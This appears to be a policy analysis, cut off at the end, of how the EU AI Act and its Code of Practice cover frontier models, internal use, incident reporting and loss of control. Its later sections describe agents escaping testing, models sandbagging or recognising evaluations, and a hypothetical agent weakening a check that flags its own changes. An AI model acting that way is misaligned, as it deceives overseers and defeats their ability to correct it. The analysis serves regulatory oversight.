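In the Commission's view, the rules apply long before a model is used internally. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the Commission's 2025 guidelines date a model's lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run, the long first stage of training on general data. In September 2026, the Commission told Soares (2026), for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, runs "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

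Freshfields, a law firm, traces the lifecycle duties to recitals 114 and 115. Recital 114, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114*, says providers must evaluate a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". The duty to notify the Commission can also start before training. These provisions would make little sense if the rules covered nothing a company did before release.

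However, they assume that the model will be released. Pistillo warns against confusing early duties for a model that the Act covers with the question of whether it covers a model that stays inside the company. Suppose a company starts pre-training in January and begins selling the model in the EU in September. As the provider of a model on the market, it can then be asked by the AI Office what it did about the model's risks in January. If the company instead decides in August to keep the model for itself, the model never reaches the market, and those early duties apply only if internal use counts as market entry. A business decision made months later can therefore determine whether the training run is regulated. A company that plans to keep its best model in-house has much less reason to comply from the beginning than one that expects to sell.

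Whether the Act covers models in testing became a practical dispute in summer 2026, when agents under test broke into outside organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on the AI Office's powers over models still in testing. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, thinks the AI Office has sufficient legal powers but lacks the resources and political backing to use them.

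An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a narrower position than the lifecycle statement suggests. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Euronews reported that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Both statements can be true if providers have duties during testing that the AI Office will not enforce until something goes wrong. In that case, the duties are a weak safeguard before release, because the office would normally learn of a failure only after the harm.

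### Five cases

A developer halfway through pre-training a model in Texas, with plans to sell it in Europe, must already notify the Commission if the model is above the compute threshold. The Commission considers that the duties on systemic risk have begun too. The dispute is over Article 2(8), which excludes "development activity" before market entry and contains no exception for large training runs. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of Pistillo's memorandum, leaves open whether pre-training falls within that exclusion. If the developer has no plans to release the model or use it in a product, there is little basis for any duty at this stage. Even on Pistillo's reading, the Act would not cover the model until the company put it to use.

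The Commission has said that it will not enforce the Act for an unreleased model undergoing a security test if the model stays within the test environment, and critics say that the Act does not apply in that case. It is disputed whether the Act applies once the model breaks out. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent has been put into service. The Act's text supports this, because putting into service means supplying a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intends an escape. Article 2(1) also does not list an effect on the EU market as a trigger for the Act. The closest trigger is use of a system's output in the Union, but recital 22 limits that to output "intended to be used in the Union".

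The exception for real-world testing may not help the Commission much either. The Act uses the term for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, which excludes an agent that gets loose on the internet by accident, even though the term would naturally describe that case.

The Commission has a better argument if the model under test comes from the same pre-training run as one already on the market, since it counts the two as one model. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), this applies to development both before and after market entry. The version under test would then be part of a model already on the market, and Article 2(8) excludes only activity before a model enters the market. This argument would cover many tests of new versions without any theory about escapes. It would not cover the first tests of a model from a new pre-training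 run, where a large jump in capability is most likely to appear. Outsiders also seldom know which versions share a run.

The strongest case for applying the Act to internal use is a coding agent that a company's staff in the EU use every day. The agent is an AI system under the Act, and the company is plainly using it in the Union. The staff's regular work is hard to describe as testing before first use. Whether separate duties apply to the model inside the agent depends on recital 97 and on what the agent does. If it writes code for a service that the company sells, the company is using it in a process that is arguably essential to that service, which matches the Commission's example of placing a model on the market. If it only helps researchers with experiments, the company can point to the exclusion in Article 3(63). There is also no agreed point at which a trial among a few engineers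 becomes use. Kwon and Casper note that a company may come to rely on an internal system gradually, without a single moment of deployment.

If the same agent is available only to staff in the United States, most of this argument no longer applies, because the company is not using the agent in the Union and is not a deployer located there. Pistillo points to Article 2(1)(c), under which the Act can apply if an American developer's internal system produces research results that colleagues in Europe then use. The wording allows this, and legislators included the provision to prevent circumvention. But Article 2(1)(c) covers only systems, and Article 2(1)(a) requires a model to be on the market "in the Union", so the Act may cover the agent without imposing the duties for the model. Recital 22 also describes a different situation, in which a European firm contracts work out to a foreign one that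 uses high-risk AI.

A regulator could instead rely on the European Commission's example of essential internal processes, which treats a model used in them as available on the Union market. An agent in California that maintains a chatbot sold in Germany might qualify. It is unclear whether serving European customers is a sufficient link to the EU when the model never leaves the United States. If it is not, a developer could avoid the model duties for an internal agent by withholding the agent from its European offices. A new model that the agent helped to build would still be covered once it went on sale in Europe.

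A release to a few selected customers is easier to classify. In spring 2026, Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos to vetted partners under Project Glasswing to reduce misuse, particularly in cybercrime, and to give defenders time to prepare, as Kuśmierz describes in *New era of compliance in the EU for large general-purpose AI models*. Under the Act, a model can be placed on the market without a public release or a minimum number of customers, and free access is treated like a sale. The Commission's examples of placing on the market include access through an API and integration into a customer's own infrastructure. Giving one business in the EU access to Claude Mythos for its commercial work would therefore have placed the model on the market. If the model met the conditions for systemic risk, all the duties for that class would also have applied.

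Some marginal cases remain arguable, such as an outside laboratory in the EU that receives the model only to test its safety, or a European employee who logs in to an American partner's account. Kuśmierz, who heads compliance at the firm Penteris, presents the restricted release as an approach that other providers may soon need to follow, but does not address whether any of the partners had access in the EU. Their location is legally decisive, because if all of them used the model outside the EU, Anthropic had not placed it on the EU market by giving them access, however capable it was. Even if there had been a European partner, the AI Office could not have enforced the duties that spring, because its powers began only in August.

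## What providers of the most capable models must do

Article 53 of the AI Act sets out the basic duties for providers of general-purpose models. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) lists them as technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. These duties produce useful records, but none requires the provider to make the model safer.

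Article 55 does that for models with systemic risk. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

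The article does not specify which tests are good enough, how much risk is too much, or how many days count as undue delay. Signatories of the Code of Practice follow its safety chapter on these points. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, reproduces the chapter on its website artificialintelligenceact.eu as *Safety & Security Chapter*.

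Suppose a company that has signed the Code is training a model for coding agents and plans to sell it in the EU from 1 September 2027. On 1 February it notifies the Commission that training will take more than 10^25 FLOP.

### The framework and its risk tiers

The company first needs a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it manages systemic risk across its models. It must approve the framework within four weeks of the notification, so by 1 March, and at least two weeks before release. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has released a sample framework that anyone may copy.

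The core of the framework is a set of "systemic risk tiers". Each tier is a measurable level of capability, and the framework outlines the safeguards the company would need on reaching it. The framework must always include "at least one systemic risk tier that has not been reached", so that the company has defined the next danger level before its model gets there. For cyberattacks, our company might test its model on 100 simulated break-ins to corporate networks. Tier 1 starts at 20 successes and requires the company to monitor accounts for misuse. Tier 2 starts at 60, and from there only vetted customers may use the model for hacking tasks. These numbers are invented, because the Code doesn't provide any.

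The framework must also specify who in the company is responsible for what. The Code presumes that a provider has allocated these responsibilities appropriately if, among other things, a board committee oversees risk management, the executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks they create, and a different executive monitors them. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis with a checklist for providers, focuses on this measure because it is the part of the commitment that most needs clarification.

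### Identifying and testing the risks

During training, the company runs light, mostly automated tests at trigger points it chooses, such as each doubling of compute or the day staff first get access. It does the full assessment before release. Every signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The company must also look for other risks, drawing on a long list of examples that includes major accidents and the concentration of power. For each risk it writes scenarios, such as a criminal gang using the coding agent to find flaws in hospital software and write working attacks.

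Weak testing can make a dangerous model look harmless, so testers must try to bring out everything the model can do. They must be at least as skilled as the people in the scenario, and if those people could retrain the model and connect it to hacking tools, the testers must do so too. They must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, in which a model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms. The Code entitles testers to adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. It describes 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations.

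Suppose that version succeeds in 50 of the 100 break-ins. That is below the start of tier 2, but the company must add a safety margin for imperfect tests, later gains in capability and safeguards that attackers bypass. A margin of 15 raises the model's score to 65 and puts it in tier 2, while a margin of 5 leaves it in tier 1. The Code requires the margin to "be appropriate for the systemic risk", but the company chooses its size.

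### The decision whether to proceed

A model that reaches a tier may still be released. Under Measure 4.2, signatories may continue to develop, release or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. If they cannot judge the risks acceptable, or can foresee that they soon won't be able to, they must hold the model back or restrict it as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Our company limits hacking tasks to vetted security firms and asks its testers to get round the limit. They now manage 10 break-ins instead of 50, and the company declares the risk acceptable. The commitment also covers development and internal use, where how far the Act applies is disputed.

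Anyone who steals the model's parameters could run it without these safeguards. The company must therefore protect the parameters against at least a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the theft. It must also protect them against insiders, who under the Code include a model that tries to copy itself out of the company. The company has to plan for hackers working for a state, who may have far larger budgets, only if it expects them to attack. A model is exempt from these security measures if a more capable one is freely available for download.

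### The Model Report and outside evaluators

The company sets out its case in a Safety and Security Model Report, which is due at the AI Office by the time the model goes on sale. The report must contain:

- a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold;
- all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
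- how the company uses the model, including to develop or oversee other models;
- how it intends to develop the model over the next six months.

The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the sale. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, which in our example means 22 September. The company must still promptly send an interim version that gives its reasons for proceeding, but officials might not see the test results until three weeks after customers get the model.

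Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been through the full process or have been on the market before the Code came out. The newer model must not score higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk, and the company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. A cheaper, weaker version of an existing product would usually qualify. A model that clearly beats everything its company has released would qualify only if the company knew enough about another firm's model to use that as the reference.

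The second exception applies if the company cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It can then release the model without outside evaluation, but must account for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that there may be too few qualified assessors, and that developers have considerable contractual leverage over the terms of an evaluation. Outside evaluation is therefore a weaker check, because a company may have a genuine excuse for going without evaluators, and any it does find depend on its cooperation.

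The AI Office is trying to decide which external evaluators count as qualified. At a workshop in July 2026, it presented a proposed system for scoring evaluators on their skills and independence to experts from 19 organisations, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Commission's *Call for participants* announces another workshop, in January 2027, on evaluators who work inside a company for an extended period with employee-like access. This arrangement would suit fast-changing models better than a test lasting a few weeks, but the Code as written does not require it.

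### Monitoring and incidents after release

After 1 September the company must monitor how the model behaves in use, for instance through user feedback, bug bounties or privacy-preserving analysis of its logs. It must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model is "similarly safe or safer". It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

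If something goes wrong, the deadline for a first report to the AI Office depends on the harm. The deadline runs from the day the company learns its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion of involvement is enough to require a report.

| Serious incident | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-copying of the model's weights | 5 days |
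| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

Suppose the company learns on 6 December that a customer's coding agent has broken into a supplier's network. If the breach is serious, the first report is due by 11 December. It must cover the dates, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report analysing the root cause within 60 days of resolving it.

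The five-day rule goes further than the Act. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by harm to people, infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment, and does not list a cybersecurity breach as such. A company that has not signed the Code could argue that it need not report a break-in that caused none of those harms. The difference matters in practice because the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in autumn 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

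### How the procedure adapts to better models

Because a single assessment before release would soon be out of date, the company must update its Model Report whenever a material change to the model, or anything else, seriously weakens its case that the risk is acceptable. If the company changes the model deliberately and plans to sell the changed version, it must finish the update and the underlying assessment before doing so. It must also update the reports for its most capable models on the market every six months. This six-month rule does not apply if a model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed, if the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable model is less than a month from release.

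The company must review its framework at least every 12 months after releasing the model, and sooner if a serious incident or a new way of developing models casts doubt on the framework. The review covers how the company expects to develop and use its models over the following year, and any cases where it broke its own rules.

For each risk with tiers, the company must estimate in its framework when it will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions. Our company might put the chance of reaching tier 3 for cyberattacks by mid-2028 at 50%. The AI Office would then know that a more dangerous model is likely, even before anybody has started to train it. With forecasts from all signatories, the office could judge whether companies across the field expect more dangerous models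 within months or years. A forecast does not oblige the company to slow down, but if the company had predicted that it would need the tier 3 safeguards in 2028, it would struggle to explain why they were not ready.

The standard providers must meet also rises over time, because the Code repeatedly requires "state of the art" methods instead of naming particular tests. It defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. Best practice is whatever providers of these models accept as working best. Research from outside the companies can therefore raise the standard above what providers already accept.

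The text of the Code can also become outdated. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the chapter, the experts who led the drafting asked for reviews at a regular interval, such as every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases. Two years is a long time in this field, so between updates the Code will have to adapt mainly through its provisions on changed models and new forecasts.

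### Who sets the acceptable level of risk

All of these steps depend on how much risk the company judges acceptable. The company defines the tiers, picks the safety margin and decides whether the remaining risk is high enough to stop a release. A rival could start tier 2 at 80 successful break-ins instead of 60 and sell the same model, with the same test results, to anyone. The Code requires both companies to justify their choices, but it sets no maximum probability of harm and allows risk estimates as loose as "moderate".

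The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers' safety frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

A regulator could set a limit on harm and still let each company choose how to show that it stays below that limit. There are good reasons to let companies choose the tests, because they know their models best, nobody can reliably turn a score on simulated break-ins into the probability of a disaster, and a test that legislators fixed in 2025 might have been useless by 2026. These reasons don't justify letting a company decide how much danger the public should bear, and a company that earns money from the release is badly placed to make that decision.

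Some company frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a developer consider releasing a model it would otherwise hold back if a competitor has already released an unsafe one. The reasoning is that one more dangerous model adds little to the danger. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office discussed these clauses with signatories in July 2026 and told them they could invoke the clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with appropriate evidence and procedures. This limits companies' discretion but does not ban the clauses.

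Martino Lena (2026) complains more broadly in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that providers also decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. This is somewhat overstated for signatories, who must justify the decision to proceed in the Model Report and keep a record of key decisions for the AI Office. The complaint is stronger when applied to comparisons between companies. If each company measures danger on its own scale, officials can check it against its own promises but cannot easily tell which company is taking the greater risk.

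### Signatories and everyone else

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 21 companies had signed the whole Code by September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. The safety chapter is relevant only to providers with a model in the top class, and its drafters assumed there would be 5 to 15 such providers worldwide.

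Meta refused to sign the Code. Its executive Joel Kaplan said in a July 2025 statement, reproduced by Mondaq, that the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either as of January 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Some of the strongest openly downloadable models therefore come from companies that have not signed the Code.

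Signing the Code brings less legal protection than people often assume. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the benefit as a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators will treat adherence to the Code as compliance with the Act. But Article 55(2) uses that phrase only for harmonised standards, the technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Until such a standard is published, providers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states sit, have confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose. However, the official text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states in its opening objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so the AI Office can find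 that a company followed the Code and still broke the law.

For models, the Code still stands in for a harmonised standard. Legislators postponed the high-risk duties because European standards were delayed, but those standards are for AI systems and would not settle how to test a frontier model for systemic risk.

A company that has not signed the Code has the same duties under Article 55, but must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". In practice the Code is still the standard. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler infers from these requests that the office expects companies either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another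 way.

Meta's objection could matter here if a dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice. Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators, and recital 114 refers to "internal or independent external testing", so a non-signatory could argue that thorough tests by its own staff are enough. The Commission holds that outside evaluators are a key element of the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The company's argument is a reasonable reading of the text, but it would still have to persuade the Commission that its internal tests were as reliable as independent ones.

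### How well companies meet the Code

Nobody appears to have published a 2026 assessment that scores signatories' frameworks and Model Reports against the Code's own measures. The closest is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which uses different criteria. It graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, that cover how each company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. Scores were low, which the researchers, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, attributed partly to the field being young. More seriously, they found that many commitments were too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

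The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had fuller frameworks as the compliance deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions. The Code addresses audits and decision-making authority in some form but does not require quantitative thresholds. The index used evidence up to 3 June 2026, two months before enforcement began, so companies may have improved their frameworks since. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reports that OpenAI set out at the end of July how its practices align with the Code, but this is the company's own account.

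Outsiders would struggle to compare signatories' frameworks and Model Reports, because signatories have to publish only summaries of them, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove commercially sensitive details from these summaries. The AI Office receives the full frameworks, and Model Reports redacted only where national security law requires it. It is the only outside body entitled to compare these documents across all signatories.

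## How the rules treat loss of control

Loss of control is one of the four risks that every signatory of the Code of Practice must assess, but the articles of the AI Act do not name it. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks and their sources. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk by its reach or its effects, such as harm to public safety, and the examples of systemic risks are in a recital rather than in that definition.

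The European Commission's *Recital 110* lists risks ranging from major accidents to disinformation, and two of them concern control. One is "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", where alignment means that a model pursues what people want it to. The other is the risk that models copy themselves or train other models. The recital attributes these concerns to "international approaches", which Article 56 requires the AI Office to take into account in codes of practice. The Code cites both provisions when it includes loss of control among the four risks.

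For a company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, control is therefore mentioned only in a recital, which cannot add a duty to Article 55. The company would still struggle to argue that the Act does not cover loss of control, because a frontier model that nobody could shut down would threaten public safety on any reading of Article 3(65). It could more easily dispute how likely that is and how much testing it calls for.

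### What counts as losing control

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines the risk as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The "or" means that losing any one of these abilities is enough. A model would meet the definition if engineers could still switch it off but could no longer retrain it to behave differently, or if it obeyed a stop command only most of the time.

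The Code's definition of loss of control does not specify which people must have lost it. A developer that cannot recall published copies of its model has probably not lost control in the Code's sense, because the causes the definition lists are all things the model itself does, such as deceiving people, copying itself, seeking power or improving other AI models on its own.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, compared definitions of loss of control and found that even the two with the broadest expert backing, those in the *International AI Safety Report* and the Code, disagree. In the report, control is lost only if there is no clear path to regaining it, while the Code does not require the loss to be irreversible. If an agent disabled its monitoring and ran for two days before engineers cut off its servers, the event would fit the Code's definition but not the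 report's. The Code's broader definition suits a regulator better, because enforcement would come too late once a loss was clearly permanent.

It also covers events that differ widely in severity. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees: "deviation", which causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain; "bounded" loss of control, which causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain; and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as human extinction. The Code has no such scale, so each company decides how bad an event must be to count against a release.

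### Where the risk comes from

The Code lists possible sources of systemic risk under three headings. The table gives the ones most relevant to control.

| Kind of source | Examples |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Acting autonomously; planning far ahead; recognising an evaluation; evading human oversight; copying or improving itself; automating AI research and development |
| Tendencies | Misalignment with human intent; harmful resistance to changes in its goals; power-seeking; disregard for the law; collusion with other models |
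| Permissions and circumstances | Access to tools, computing power or physical systems; a low level of human oversight; weak security; poor explainability |

The entry on AI research regulates its automation as a risk but does not forbid it. Automated research belongs on the list because the model that does the research helps shape the next model. If it writes the training code, picks the data and grades the results, its flaws can pass to its successor, and the people nominally in charge may understand each generation less than the one before. The new model may also be ready before anyone has worked out how to test it.

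Stix and colleagues would concentrate on the third row. They think capabilities and tendencies are currently too poorly understood to base precautions on, whereas a company knows which permissions it has granted. It can refuse an agent write access to its training code without first settling whether the agent would misuse it. They say AI research, like critical infrastructure and military use, may deserve to be treated as a high-stakes setting. The weakness is that a model's provider sets permissions only in its own systems. Customers set them everywhere else, and commercial pressure pushes both to grant more.

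### What a provider has to do about it

The general procedure is the same as for the other three risks, but each step is harder when the model itself may be the adversary. The company in the earlier example, which is training a model for coding agents, might also use the agent to maintain its own training code. One of its scenarios might be that the model, which has learned to make tests pass by any means that works, weakens a check that keeps flagging its changes. An automated monitor misses this, and the engineer on duty approves the change without reading it. The next model then learns the same habit under a weaker check.

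Risk modelling means working out how the model could lead to harm, then estimating how likely and how severe that harm is. With invented numbers, the company might estimate a 10% chance of tampering in a given month, a 20% chance that the monitor misses it, and a 50% chance that the engineer misses it too. Multiplying these gives a 1% chance of undetected tampering that month. The calculation is valid only if each probability assumes that the earlier failures have already happened. If the monitor is a copy of the same model as the agent, it may overlook the kinds of changes the agent tends to make, and the true figure could be several times higher.

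The company then has to test the model's tendencies as well as its capabilities. The Code of Practice suggests simulations, adversarial testing and "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw so they can study it. It also requires some open-ended testing, to look for behaviour that nobody predicted. Test conditions have to be close enough to real use for the results to apply there, and a company can support its case that they are by documenting where the two differ.

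Possible mitigations include removing training data that might teach a model to misstate its reasoning, monitoring its outputs, and protecting the other safeguards from the model itself. Because the Code counts models among insider threats, the company must also run them in sealed-off computing environments (sandboxes) and check training data for tampering. Some mitigations interfere with the tests. In the Code's example, training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later instances harder to identify. The company must disclose such limitations in its Model Report.

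The tiers fit loss of control less well. Companies must define them by a model's capabilities and may also include its tendencies. Defining tiers by capability works for cyberattacks, where a criminal supplies the intent and what the model can do matters most. But a tier based only on capability treats two models alike if they are equally able to rewrite training code, even if one tampers with a check once in 20 tasks and the other once in 10,000. Relying on capability is still reasonable in some cases, because a model that cannot carry out a harmful act is safe whatever its tendencies, and tendencies are harder to measure. This reasoning weakens as models improve, because once every leading model can carry out that act, a capability tier no longer separates the dangerous ones from the rest.

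### How companies define the threshold

Each company writes its own tiers, so companies measure different things when they assess loss of control. A tier for cyberattacks can be concrete. In METR's sample framework, a model reaches the tier if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. Loss of control is not a task that evaluators can time, so companies look for something that would come before it.

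*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects that its models' overall capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI automating research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

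Stix and colleagues describe Google DeepMind's 2025 policy as a voluntary commitment to assess the capabilities a model would need to "undermine human control". They found that OpenAI discussed loss of control among the societal impacts in its system cards, the documents that accompany its releases.

These approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same situation. A company could double its research speed with models that show no sign of evading oversight, which would meet Anthropic's threshold but might not meet Google DeepMind's. A model could also be good at evading oversight but poor at research. The Code permits both approaches and would be stronger if it required both, because Anthropic's shows how fast the problem is growing and Google DeepMind's shows whether a particular model could cause it.

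### What the articles leave out

The Act's articles lack three rules that would bear directly on control. The table compares each with the nearest provision in the Act and in the Code.

| Missing rule | Nearest provision in the Act | What the Code adds |
|---|---|---|
| A duty to keep a model correctable and able to be shut down | Article 14 requires a way to halt high-risk systems; Article 55 requires only that providers assess and mitigate risks | Treats the loss of these abilities as a risk to assess |
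| A limit on AI research run by AI | Article 55 extends to the sources of systemic risk | Lists the capability as a source; makes companies report how they use a model to develop others |
| A fixed level of risk at which development must stop | None; 10^25 FLOP brings extra duties and is not a ceiling | Companies must not proceed if the risk is unacceptable, but they define "unacceptable" |

The first gap is that Article 14 of the Act requires a stop button in high-risk systems but not in the models they are built on. The Commission can also have a model withdrawn from the market, which ends its sale but does not ensure that the developer can still correct the model or stop every copy of it.

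Regulators could use the reference to sources of risk in Article 55 to argue that a provider which hands most of its research to an AI model has to mitigate the danger in doing so. But Article 55 does not specify how much human involvement would be enough, and the provider could answer that it had assessed the danger and assigned a second model to watch the first. It is also disputed whether the duties apply to internal use, which includes this kind of research.

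The third gap matters most when companies are racing each other, because the company that decides whether it must halt a training run could lose its lead by halting.

### Whether the duty can work

A duty to assess a risk is only as useful as the assessment is reliable. In December 2026, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, from the UK government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, reported that models have become harder to monitor and often consider that they may be under evaluation. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, good results show only how it behaves in tests. The suspicion may not change the model's behaviour, but an evaluator who sees good behaviour cannot easily tell whether it did.

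The Code addresses part of this problem by requiring testers to guard against models deliberately underperforming. After release, companies must give some outside evaluators access to any chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before answering. Companies must also tell the AI Office about material changes in the risk landscape, and one of the Code's examples is a chain of thought that has become harder for people to read. The office should therefore learn when the tests are becoming less useful, though there may be no better tests for it to request.

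Automated research is where outsiders have tested a company's own assessment most thoroughly. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on internal performance data, computing and staffing records, and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Its main estimate is that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the period of comparison as March 2024 to October 2025. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors that do the same in turn.)

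*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks. The figure falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may be of little use for judging messier work.

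Even so, a doubling would mean a much larger change inside the company. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimates how much larger. Better models come from more training compute and from better methods, which let a developer do more with the same compute. If only the methods are speeding up, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and also compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

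speed of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute keeps growing as before, researchers need the equivalent of four to nine times as much labour to discover methods two to three times as fast. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra settles on about ten times as much labour.

Anthropic's staff informally report that AI speeds up their work by a factor of about 12. This agreement with the formula is weaker support than it looks, because people judge their own speedup poorly and the formula is deliberately simplified. If the factor is even roughly right, it directly affects human control, because a researcher who does ten days' work in one has a tenth of the time to check each piece, unless AI does the checking too.

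Faster progress also means that more changes between the Code's scheduled updates. If progress doubles in speed, the six months between Model Report updates bring as much progress as a year did before, and the year between framework reviews brings as much as two years did. Companies must update sooner after a material change, but only if they recognise the change as material.

Anthropic's record on its own threshold shows how hard that can be. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the company's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and it did not account for the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research at an earlier stage. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the August edition.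 It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

That same week, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra thought the company had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

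Anthropic deserves some credit for giving critics access to private data and letting them publish their disagreement. The episode is still evidence against relying on self-assessment, because a careful company with a written threshold and expert reviewers took months to settle whether it had crossed that threshold. Most developers have not allowed comparable scrutiny. Unlike METR's readers, the AI Office is entitled to Model Reports without commercial redactions. But these reports cover individual models, and the Code does not clearly require a company to report how fast its research as a whole is accelerating, so the AI Office could read every report and still miss the trend that METR found.

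### Whether the Act lacks the right concepts

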